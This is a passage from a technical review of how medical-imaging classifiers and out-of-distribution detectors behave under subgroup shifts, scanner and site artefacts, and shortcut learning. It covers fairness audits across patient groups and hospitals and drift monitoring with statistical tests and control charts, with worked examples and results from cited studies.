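| Only patients of African descent, or only Asian patients | 500 | 100% |
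| Only the lowest image quality accepted in the reference batch | 500 | 100% |
| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 500 | 100% |
| Only Latin American patients | 2,000 | Close to 100% |
| Only women | 30,000 | 79% |

A short calculation explains part of the pattern. Suppose the second network could read a patient's group perfectly from the image, and the new batch contains only group $g$, which has a share $\pi_g$ of the reference batch. The network's best strategy is to call every member of $g$ "new" and everyone else "reference". It is then wrong only about the members of $g$ in the reference batch, so with batches of equal size its accuracy is

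$$1 - \frac{\pi_g}{2}.$$

This is 97% for Asian patients, whose images make up about 5% of the reference batch, but only 65% for Latin American patients, whose images make up about 70%. A shift towards the majority group is hard to detect because most of the reference batch already resembles the new batch.

A shift to women only was much harder to detect than a shift to Latin American patients only, although by this formula its limit of 70% should have made it slightly easier. This is probably because the network first has to learn what distinguishes a woman's retina from a man's, and human experts can't see any difference. With 1,000 training images, the test detected the all-female batch in 4% to 8% of trials, about the false alert rate, whether the batch had 10 images or 500. A larger batch doesn't help until the network has learned the difference.

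The shift that was hardest to detect, in patients' sex, also did little harm here. The retinopathy classifier had a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.98 for both sexes. Some shifts that were easy to detect had mixed effects. The classifier graded retinopathy less accurately in patients with other eye conditions, but its sensitivity for referable disease was higher in these patients (0.82) than in everyone else (0.58). Because a shift need not make performance worse, Koch and colleagues treat an alert as a reason to investigate.

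These simulated shifts were also extreme. The share of White patients at a real clinic is more likely to rise from 11% to 30% than to 100%, and all three tests detected a shift in image quality less often when the researchers made it weaker.

### Groups that nobody recorded

A comparison by ethnicity or sex can only reveal gaps between recorded groups. *Hidden stratification* means that a single label covers several kinds of case and the classifier does badly on one of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from chest X-rays and cites Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) on why it matters. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "effusion" also show a tube. A classifier can learn to rely on the tube and then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors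 may not have diagnosed or treated yet.

Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, describe the same problem in the NIH collection, where most X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain. To reproduce it in skin images, where bandages appeared only on benign lesions, they digitally added bandages to a small number of malignant ones. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 56% of the malignant lesions with bandages, compared with an average of 80% across the four combinations of diagnosis and presence of a bandage.

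Some recent work searches for hidden groups automatically. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, argue that developers need to monitor performance in fine detail to find gaps between patient groups. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, fitted a set of Gaussian distributions to a network's features for 9,948 skin images and treated each distribution as a cohort. The classifier's AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 0.82 in one of the seven cohorts and 0.61 in another. (One cohort had no malignant lesions, so it has no AUROC.) The cohorts matched the patients' sex and age only weakly, so a comparison by sex and age could easily miss the worst cohort.

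Masroor and colleagues also report that the classifier's probabilities were less reliable in cohorts with more cancer. This result needs care because they measured reliability with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, which tends to rise as an outcome gets closer to 50:50. In the cohort with an AUROC of 0.61, 36% of lesions were malignant. The classifier's Brier score there was 0.226, barely better than the 0.231 it would have got by giving every lesion a 36% probability of cancer.

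The study didn't test an OOD score, but its method shows why one might not help. If a developer fitted a Mahalanobis score to the same Gaussian clouds, an image near the centre of the worst cohort would get a low score, so the system would accept it.

### Confidence thresholds and the worst-off group

Jones and colleagues tested a score directly by letting classifiers abstain when confidence was low. Their confidence measure ranks images in the same order as the softmax score, so the results also apply to a system that uses the softmax score to decide when to abstain.

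Accepting fewer inputs raised average accuracy in all five datasets, but often didn't raise it for the worst-off group. When classifiers had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold became stricter. On the chest X-rays, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. The classifiers often gave wrong answers with high confidence for these groups, so a stricter threshold removed some correct answers and kept many of the errors.

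Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which equals the confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. The system accepts an image if the margin is above $\tau$ (a right answer) or below $-\tau$ (a wrong one). Suppose 90% of patients are in a group with a mean margin of 1 and 10% are in a group with a mean margin of −0.25, and margins in both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Without a threshold, the classifier is right on 84% of the first group and 40% of the second. At $\tau = 1$, which means a top probability of at least 88% on their confidence scale, it is right on 96% of the accepted images from the first group and 32% of those from the second. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, so a reader given only the average would see an improvement and miss the decline in the second group.

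Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, reported a less discouraging result for skin lesions. They compared patients aged 60 and over with younger ones, using an ordinary network and an uncertainty estimate from an ensemble. As they removed the most uncertain predictions, accuracy rose in both groups and the gap between them narrowed. The network made more errors in one group, but the estimated uncertainty was usually higher for those errors.

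The two results are compatible. A threshold helps the worse-off group if the classifier tends to be unsure when it is wrong about that group. Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which classifiers were known to rely on misleading cues such as the chest tube, and these cues can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer.

Mehta and colleagues then trained a network on equal numbers of older and younger patients. This reduced the gap between them when every prediction was kept, but it lowered accuracy in both groups, and the gap now grew as uncertain predictions were removed. They conclude that a network can give fairer predictions but worse uncertainty estimates. Some of the damage may come from having less training data, because they balanced the groups by discarding images. In a second task, outlining brain tumours, the balanced network had 60 training scans and the ordinary one had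 198.

### Fairness at a second hospital

A developer who finds a gap can try to close it, but the result may not last when the classifier moves. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on a collection from Boston and tested them on collections from elsewhere. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier misses disease. (For the label "no finding", this means calling a sick patient healthy.)

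Classifiers that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of a finding and a patient attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lung and age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, so the classifiers that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were positive but weak (below 0.5).

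In one case, a "no finding" classifier from Stanford called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A hospital that relied on the Stanford audit would not have known to expect this gap.

Researchers disagree on how well the remedies work even on data from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues found that several training methods closed the gaps on Boston data without lowering overall performance much. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained over 7,000 models and found no method significantly better than ordinary training, on data from the same source or from elsewhere. The findings probably differ partly because Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a fixed threshold, while Zong and colleagues compared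 AUROC (here for the classifier's diagnosis), which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals. AUROC didn't differ significantly between race groups for any classifier at either hospital. But the false positive rate, the share of X-rays without a finding that the classifier called positive, differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false positives per 100 such X-rays at the first and 6 at the second.

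The classifiers seem to rank each group's X-rays about equally well, but one group's outputs are higher overall, so more of them cross the shared threshold. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. White and Indian patients in the retinal study differ in the same way, with high specificity and low sensitivity in one group and the reverse in the other. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to check the threshold for each group before retraining the classifier. An OOD detector can't replace this check, because the errors also occur on familiar images.

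These studies of fairness across sites examined classifiers, so they don't show whether an OOD score that works equally well for two groups at one hospital would do so at another.

### When a detector flags a rare group more often

An OOD score can also disadvantage a group by flagging its images too often. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that fairness, which requires equal treatment of minorities and majorities, conflicts with anomaly detection, which gives higher scores to whatever is rare. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), African Americans made up under 15% of a set of face images but accounted for many of the outliers. The paper suggests that the network used its limited capacity to encode the features of more common groups. Other causes it suggests are irrelevant features that vary a lot within a group,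 such as hats, and incorrect group labels.

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, compared how well OOD detectors performed on dark and light skin. Their classifier was trained on skin images that included few dark-skinned patients. The OOD images either showed one of two conditions missing from training or came from a collection taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones. They tested six detectors on three OOD sets, and AUROC was higher for dark skin than for light skin in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

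The largest differences came from tiny samples. For one unseen condition, a detector had an AUROC of 0.79 on dark skin and 0.38 on light skin, but there were only nine dark-skin images. In the camera and phone collection, which had 326 dark-skin images, no difference was larger than about four percentage points, and AUROC was higher on dark skin for three detectors and lower for three. This is weak evidence for a consistent advantage for either skin tone.

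Even a clearly higher AUROC for dark skin wouldn't show that dark-skinned patients were better off, because Kim and colleagues split only the OOD images by skin tone and compared each group with the same in-distribution images. If dark skin itself raises the score, it increases both the AUROC for dark skin and the number of in-distribution dark-skin images that the system sends to review.

Suppose familiar images from the common group have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, being OOD adds 2 to the score, and belonging to the rare group adds 0.5. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar images from the common group.

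| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images flagged | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| OOD images missed | 36% | 20% |
| AUROC against familiar images from the same group | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUROC against familiar images from the common group | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The detector separates in-distribution from OOD images equally well within each group. A study that compared both groups' OOD images with mostly common-group images would report better detection for the rare group, even though patients in that group waited for manual review two and a half times as often as those in the common group. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images for fairness and OOD detection, measures detection by AUROC and a related summary, neither of which shows which group gets more false alarms. To compare false alarms between groups, an auditor needs both in-distribution and OOD images from each group.

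Whether extra flagging harms a group depends on what happens after an image is flagged. If the classifier is much worse for patients in the rare group and a specialist reads the flagged images promptly, the extra review protects them. But if the classifier would have been right and the specialist has a three-week waiting list, the extra flagging delays their diagnosis for no benefit. Raising the threshold for that group alone would equalize the false alarm rates, but in the example above it would also raise the share of OOD images missed from 20% to 36%.

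### Pedestrians

Moving a pedestrian detector from a business district to streets around a school is also a subgroup shift. If the detector misses children more often than adults, it will miss a larger share of pedestrians near the school, but an OOD score may not rise.

Unlike an image classifier, a pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it recognises, and a runtime monitor may calculate a score for each box. A missed child has no box and therefore no score. A similar problem arises with the lung scans in which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's network outlined nothing. A score for the whole camera frame avoids this, but the child may take up too little of the frame to affect the score much.

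Audits by age are also hard to interpret because children appear smaller than adults in the image. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.8 metres tall standing 30 metres away is 60 pixels high, and a 1.2-metre child at the same distance is 40. To find out whether the detector has trouble with children for reasons other than their size, an auditor should compare children and adults of equal height in pixels. To estimate the danger on the road, the auditor should compare them at equal distances, because a car has to stop for both. The two comparisons can show quite different gaps between children and adults in the same data.

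Skin tone is harder to audit at this distance. The adult's head is only about 8 pixels high, so labelers will often have to guess, and the lighting affects both their guesses and the detector's performance.

For a car with a monitor, the rate that matters for each group $g$ is

$$P(\text{missed and accepted} \mid g) = P(\text{missed} \mid g) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{missed}, g).$$

Suppose the detector misses 5% of adults and 10% of children, and the monitor accepts 80% of the frames with a missed adult and 95% of those with a missed child. Then 4% of adults and 9.5% of children go undetected with no warning. The detector alone misses children twice as often as adults, and the monitor raises that ratio to about 2.4 for misses without a warning. An audit of the detector by age or skin tone measures only the first factor in the formula, the miss rate. To measure the second, the rate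 at which the monitor accepts frames with a miss, the auditors have to run the monitor on the same frames and count its decisions separately for each group.

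## Retrospective audits: scanners, sites and image artefacts

Hospitals don't assign patients to scanners at random. For example, staff take a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. These decisions leave traces in the images, and a classifier can learn to rely on those traces, as it can on chest drains, instead of the signs of disease. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

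Suppose a hospital has 500 X-rays from a portable ward machine and 500 from a clinic machine, each from a different patient. Pneumonia is present in 400 of the ward patients and 50 of the clinic patients. A classifier that only recognises the machine, and labels every ward image "pneumonia" and every clinic image "no pneumonia", is right on 400 ward images and 450 clinic images, an accuracy of 85%. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the images for testing, the link between machine and disease will be about the same in the test set, so the accuracy will also be about 85%. The OOD score should not rise on the test images, because the training set included images from both machines.

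Suppose the hospital now moves the portable machine to the clinic, where 10% of patients have pneumonia. The classifier labels every image from the machine "pneumonia" and is wrong about 90% of them. The OOD score may stay low because the training set already contained ward images of patients without pneumonia. Such images are now much more common, which makes this a subgroup shift.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

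Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%) images. The researchers trained classifiers on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC for diagnosing pneumonia, not for OOD detection.

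| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier with the highest AUROC, 0.931, did much worse on images from either hospital alone. The makeup of the test set explains the difference. In about 74% of the pairs used to calculate AUROC, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at the NIH. A model given only the hospital, not the image, ranks all of these pairs correctly. It ties on the 24% of pairs from the same hospital, which count as half, so its AUROC should be about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a model, and its AUROC was 0.861.

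A network can easily identify which hospital an image came from. One trained to do this was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Another correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients than emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%).

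To test whether a difference in prevalence causes the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
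| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is good evidence that unequal prevalence inflates the internal result. The evidence that it makes a classifier worse at other hospitals is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the interval for the 0.732, which starts at 0.645. Labelling also differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, images were labelled as showing pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

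### COVID-19 X-rays

The link between source and disease was even stronger in many early COVID-19 datasets, where every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design and tested the resulting classifiers on images from other hospitals.

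The positive images in the first dataset came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH collection. All the images in the second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the positive ones came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital. Classifiers trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the second dataset. Classifiers trained on the second dataset also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the first dataset, so taking images from one region didn't solve the problem.

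DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same drop. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of "positive" didn't explain it.

They then edited images to see what the classifier relied on. X-rays usually carry a *laterality marker*, a letter or token that identifies the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19-negative image and a positive one. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear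 in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These edits prove that the classifier could use such cues, but a few images can't show how often a cue determined its prediction.

### Rulers and annotations that raise confidence

Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. audited classifiers, not OOD scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, audited both, using artefacts absent from the classifiers' training data. In the D7P skin images, the artefact was a ruler, and the classifier had to distinguish moles (nevi) from other lesions. In the BreastMNIST breast ultrasounds, the artefact was annotation on the image, and the classes were normal, benign and malignant.

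They trained two kinds of network, ResNet18 and VGG16, on images without the artefact. The OOD set consisted of 250 skin images and 228 ultrasounds with the artefact. They also copied each OOD image and covered the artefact in the copy with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. Comparing the classifier's answers on the original and the copy shows the effect of the artefact itself.

An artefact could raise the classifier's confidence instead of lowering it. Anthony and Kamnitsas illustrate this with two skin images containing a ruler, which VGG16 classified with about as much confidence as familiar images. With the ruler present, one answer changed from wrong to right and the other from right to wrong. They suggest that the artefact may resemble a brightness pattern associated with one of the classes in training, and that networks of this type can also give high confidence to images far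 from anything in the training data.

The study tested 16 scores. The table gives the AUROC of five of them, used with ResNet18, on two tasks: separating images with the artefact from images without it, and separating wrong answers from right ones. DICE is a confidence-based method that ignores the less important connections in the network's last layer. Its settings were tuned on OOD images. The combined Mahalanobis score adds up distances from several layers.

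| Score | Rulers: detects artefact | Rulers: detects errors | Annotations: detects artefact | Annotations: detects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| DICE | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined Mahalanobis | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The feature-based Mahalanobis scores were much better at detecting the artefacts. At detecting errors, they were barely better than chance on the ultrasounds and only slightly worse than softmax on the skin images. Their weakness at catching errors therefore appeared in both tasks, but its size depends on the task.

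A softmax threshold raised the accuracy of accepted answers but hardly reduced the share of images with artefacts. Among the artefact images it accepted, a larger share of answers were correct only because of the artefact. Such answers count as successes under the usual measures but could become errors at a hospital that uses rulers differently. A Mahalanobis threshold removed more artefact images, but accuracy on the accepted images was sometimes lower than with no threshold. Applying both thresholds gave the most trustworthy answers and rejected the most images.

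A larger study, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested 40 methods, many of them on skin images with ink marks or colour charts. Most methods detected an artefact better when its colour resembled the lesion's. The Mahalanobis score, for example, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. When the colours were dissimilar, AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for feature-based methods and 1.5 points lower for confidence-based ones.

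The artefacts that were harder to detect still lowered the classifier's accuracy, black ink by about 9 percentage points and purple ink by about 20. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes mostly move an image's features along directions where the training data already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap in detection for several methods, but finding those directions requires examples of artefacts. Varying the colours during training gave mixed results.

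### Harmless signatures and familiar markers

A score can also respond to a scanner change that does no harm. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one of two makes of scanner and tested them on the other. They matched the test groups by age and by how many patients had pneumonia. Performance fell substantially when switching from one make to the other, but rose when switching the opposite way. A perfect detector of scanner changes would flag every image in both cases, even though performance improved in the second.

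The traces a scanner leaves in an image can dominate a feature-based score. *SCORPION* and other recent pathology studies compare images of the same tissue from different scanners. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), the features of all but one of the large pre-trained networks visibly grouped slides by scanner rather than by specimen. A distance score based on such features would probably flag a new scanner whether or not the diagnosis changed. But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that even if a network's features identify the scanner, the network may not use that information for diagnosis.

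*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compares methods for finding lesions in MRI scans. It reports that methods that reconstruct the image were more sensitive to the imaging protocol than methods that compare features. Lesion size affected performance more than the scanner did.

The opposite failure, a low score on a misleading image, is likely when the misleading cue is familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) demonstrated this with bird photographs in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with 70% of each kind shown against its usual background. The OOD images were landscapes with water or land but no bird, or unrelated pictures such as house numbers. At a threshold that 95% of in-distribution images passed, only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures passed with the Mahalanobis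 score, but 69% of the landscapes did. With the softmax score, 48% of the unrelated pictures and 75% of the landscapes passed.

A stronger link between bird and background also made detection worse. When the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 90%, the energy score accepted 74% of the landscapes instead of 60%. The share of unrelated pictures it accepted rose even more, from about 19% to 51%. Results varied a lot between training runs. These are natural photographs, so the numbers won't carry over to X-rays. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes the effect of such correlations on OOD detection as underexplored.

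A classifier that detects collapsed lungs can rely on the chest drains used to treat them, and perform worse when there is no drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 in images with chest drains and 0.770 in images without them. Most chest X-rays have no drain, so there is no reason to expect a missing drain to raise the OOD score for an untreated patient.

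### What preparing the data does to the evidence

Random splitting copies any link between scanner and disease into the test set. Zech and DeGrave and their colleagues kept each patient's images in the same part of the split wherever they could identify patients, but this didn't prevent the problem. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier's AUROC differed even between two datasets from the same institution. It was 0.76 on the original split of the first dataset and 0.67 on the second, which was collected over a longer period.

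Pooling data from several sites makes more scanners familiar, which should reduce false alarms. It also lets the classifier use the site as a cue if disease is more common at one of them. In Zech and colleagues' study, the pooled classifier had the highest AUROC of the three classifiers in Indiana, at 0.815, but a developer who saw only its pooled test result of 0.931 would have expected too much. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution should contribute both positive and negative cases. The experiment with five prevalence settings suggests that the proportions should also be similar across institutions.

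Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes markers in the corners, but not the other traces of the scanner. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the image and still found bias from the source of the data. After cropping, a map of the regions that influenced the classifier can only highlight lung, so it may look reassuring even if the classifier is using the scanner's contrast.

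Normalising brightness can remove some scanner differences, but not text in the image. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) finds that scanner effects vary from place to place in brain scans, so one correction for the whole image may not be enough. Matching brightness histograms would also remove the signal used by the histogram method that did well in Vasiliuk and colleagues' comparison. Some differences between images from different scanners may also be medically relevant, because hospitals send different patients to different scanners.

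### Tests that expose a shortcut

A held-out site is the most direct test for shortcuts, because a shortcut that works at the training hospitals may fail there. The auditor should run both the classifier and the OOD score, then count the classifier's errors on images the score accepts. A good result doesn't rule out shortcuts, since some also work at other sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning were similar in their two datasets, and that networks could identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tests classifiers at a separate hospital and also changes which patients count as cases and controls, for example by including patients with other kinds of pneumonia among the positive cases.

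Matched cases make it easier to attribute a change in a network's output to the scanner. *SCORPION* (2025) has the most closely matched cases, with the same tissue scanned on five machines. It compares the network's outputs for all ten pairs of scanners and reports the average and lowest agreement.

If nobody can scan the same patient twice, an auditor can edit the image instead, but the edit has to be realistic. In Stammel and colleagues' mammography tests, changing brightness, contrast or sharpness suggested that the classifiers would perform almost as well on other scanners, but their performance on real images from those scanners dropped substantially. Images from a generative model that imitated each scanner predicted the direction of the change in performance in 96% of cases, though not always its size. This model needed images from the new scanners, but not diagnoses.

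Inserting or removing an artefact tests one suspected cue at a time. The edit can leave traces, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with random patches. *RoentMod* (2025) inserts synthetic diseases instead of markers. Adding one disease to a normal chest X-ray changed the predictions for all the other diseases in every classifier it tested. Fluid in the lungs shouldn't be evidence of a hernia, for example, though some of the other changes may be reasonable because certain diseases occur together.

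When the classifier is right about the original image, an auditor can count how often adding an artefact leads to an accepted error and how often it leads to a false alarm. Cases where the classifier is right only about the altered image need a separate count, because they would otherwise look like successes.

Editing works only for cues that somebody has thought of. The emergency department's X-rays at Mount Sinai were stored with black and white reversed, and Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Automated checks can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect particular cues and found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in one popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated. Networks can also use cues that people can't easily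 see, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out. Testing at a held-out site can reveal the effect of such a cue before anyone has identified it, provided that the cue doesn't also predict the disease there.

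## Observation of medical systems in use

A test at a held-out hospital measures a classifier's performance at one point in time. Once a hospital starts using the classifier, the scanners, patients and diseases there keep changing, and staff may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one. Population monitors, such as those that Koch and colleagues tested on retinal images, don't need confirmed diagnoses.

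### How a population monitor works

To set up a monitor, a hospital chooses a *reference window*, for example 2,000 X-rays from the month when it last checked the classifier. It also needs a *test statistic*, a number that measures how much a recent batch differs from the reference window, and an *alarm limit*, the value above which staff investigate.

The simplest statistic is the change in the average OOD score. In the earlier example, the new scanner raised the average score by 0.36 standard deviations, too little for a single-image threshold to flag most of its images. But the average of 100 images has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the batch average rises by 3.6 standard errors, and an alarm set at 1.96 standard errors would detect the change in about 95% of batches.

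Scoring each image works better than averaging scores over a batch for detecting isolated cases. If one wrist X-ray among 100 chest X-rays scores ten standard deviations above average, it is easy to flag by itself but raises the batch average by only one standard error.

A plain average misses some changes, so many monitors use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(a_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \psi(b_j) \Big\rVert^2.$$

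Here the $a_i$ are features of the reference images, the $b_j$ are features of the recent ones, and $\psi$ expands each into a longer list of numbers. Suppose the reference values are −1 and 1 and the recent values are −3 and 3. Both sets average 0, but the averages of $\psi(x) = (x, x^2)$ are (0, 1) and (0, 9), whose second entries differ because the recent values are more spread out.

To find the alarm limit, the software pools the two batches, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the difference for each split. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the p-value is below about 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm. At that limit, a hospital that runs an independent test every month has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

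### Control charts for radiology

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) set alarm limits with methods that factories use to detect when a process has changed. Most of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

In their best-performing setups, a network turns each image into a list of features, and the software calculates the cosine similarity between that list and the average features of the training images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so it is a reversed OOD score, with lower values for images less like the training images. The software flags an image whose similarity is more than three standard deviations from the average similarity for the training images.

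| In-distribution images | OOD images | OOD images flagged | In-distribution images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial CT slices | CT slices in other planes | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of medical image | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| NIH chest X-rays | PadChest chest X-rays | 85.2% | 82.6% |

The CT network was trained on examples of the OOD slices, but the X-ray network learned only to separate healthy from abnormal chests. If the similarity scores followed a normal distribution, a three-sigma limit would flag 0.3% of familiar images. It flagged 11.6% of the familiar axial slices and 14.9% of the familiar adult X-rays in the test against children's X-rays. A hospital therefore can't rely on the theoretical false positive rate and should check the limit on images the network didn't train on.

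Zamzmi and colleagues simulated drift with a 60-day stream of 100 images a day. On the first 30 days, at most 1% of the images were OOD. The share then rose to between 2% and 5%, depending on the task. A three-sigma chart of the daily average often stayed within its limits, because a few OOD images barely move the average.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations over time. For the daily average $x_t$ with a normal level of $\mu_0$, the sum that detects a rise is

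$$S_t^{+} = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}^{+} + x_t - \mu_0 - k),$$

and the chart raises an alarm when $S_t^{+}$ exceeds $h$. A matching sum detects a fall. Common settings are $k = \sigma/2$ and $h = 4\sigma$. If the average rises by one standard deviation and there is no other variation, the three-sigma chart never raises an alarm. The CUSUM grows by half a standard deviation a day and passes its limit on the ninth day.

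In the simulation, CUSUM detected the change in CT slices after two days and other kinds of image on the first day. It also detected children's X-rays quickly, though it had raised some false alerts before they arrived. The children's case shows why a hospital might want both methods. On a day with 96 adults and four children, the single-image rule would flag about three of the children and 14 of the adults, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged images would mostly see adults.

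Zamzmi and colleagues warn that an alarm doesn't identify its cause. The children's X-rays came from a separate dataset, so the monitor may have detected differences in equipment as well as age. The streams were also artificial, and the study didn't measure whether a diagnostic classifier made more errors after the change.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used images with known dates and measured a classifier's performance. They ran monitors on 239,235 stored chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier looked for 14 findings. One monitor used features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), another used the classifier's outputs, and a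 third combined the two. Each test in the pandemic experiment compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. The periods were normally 30 days long, with a 30-day gap between them.

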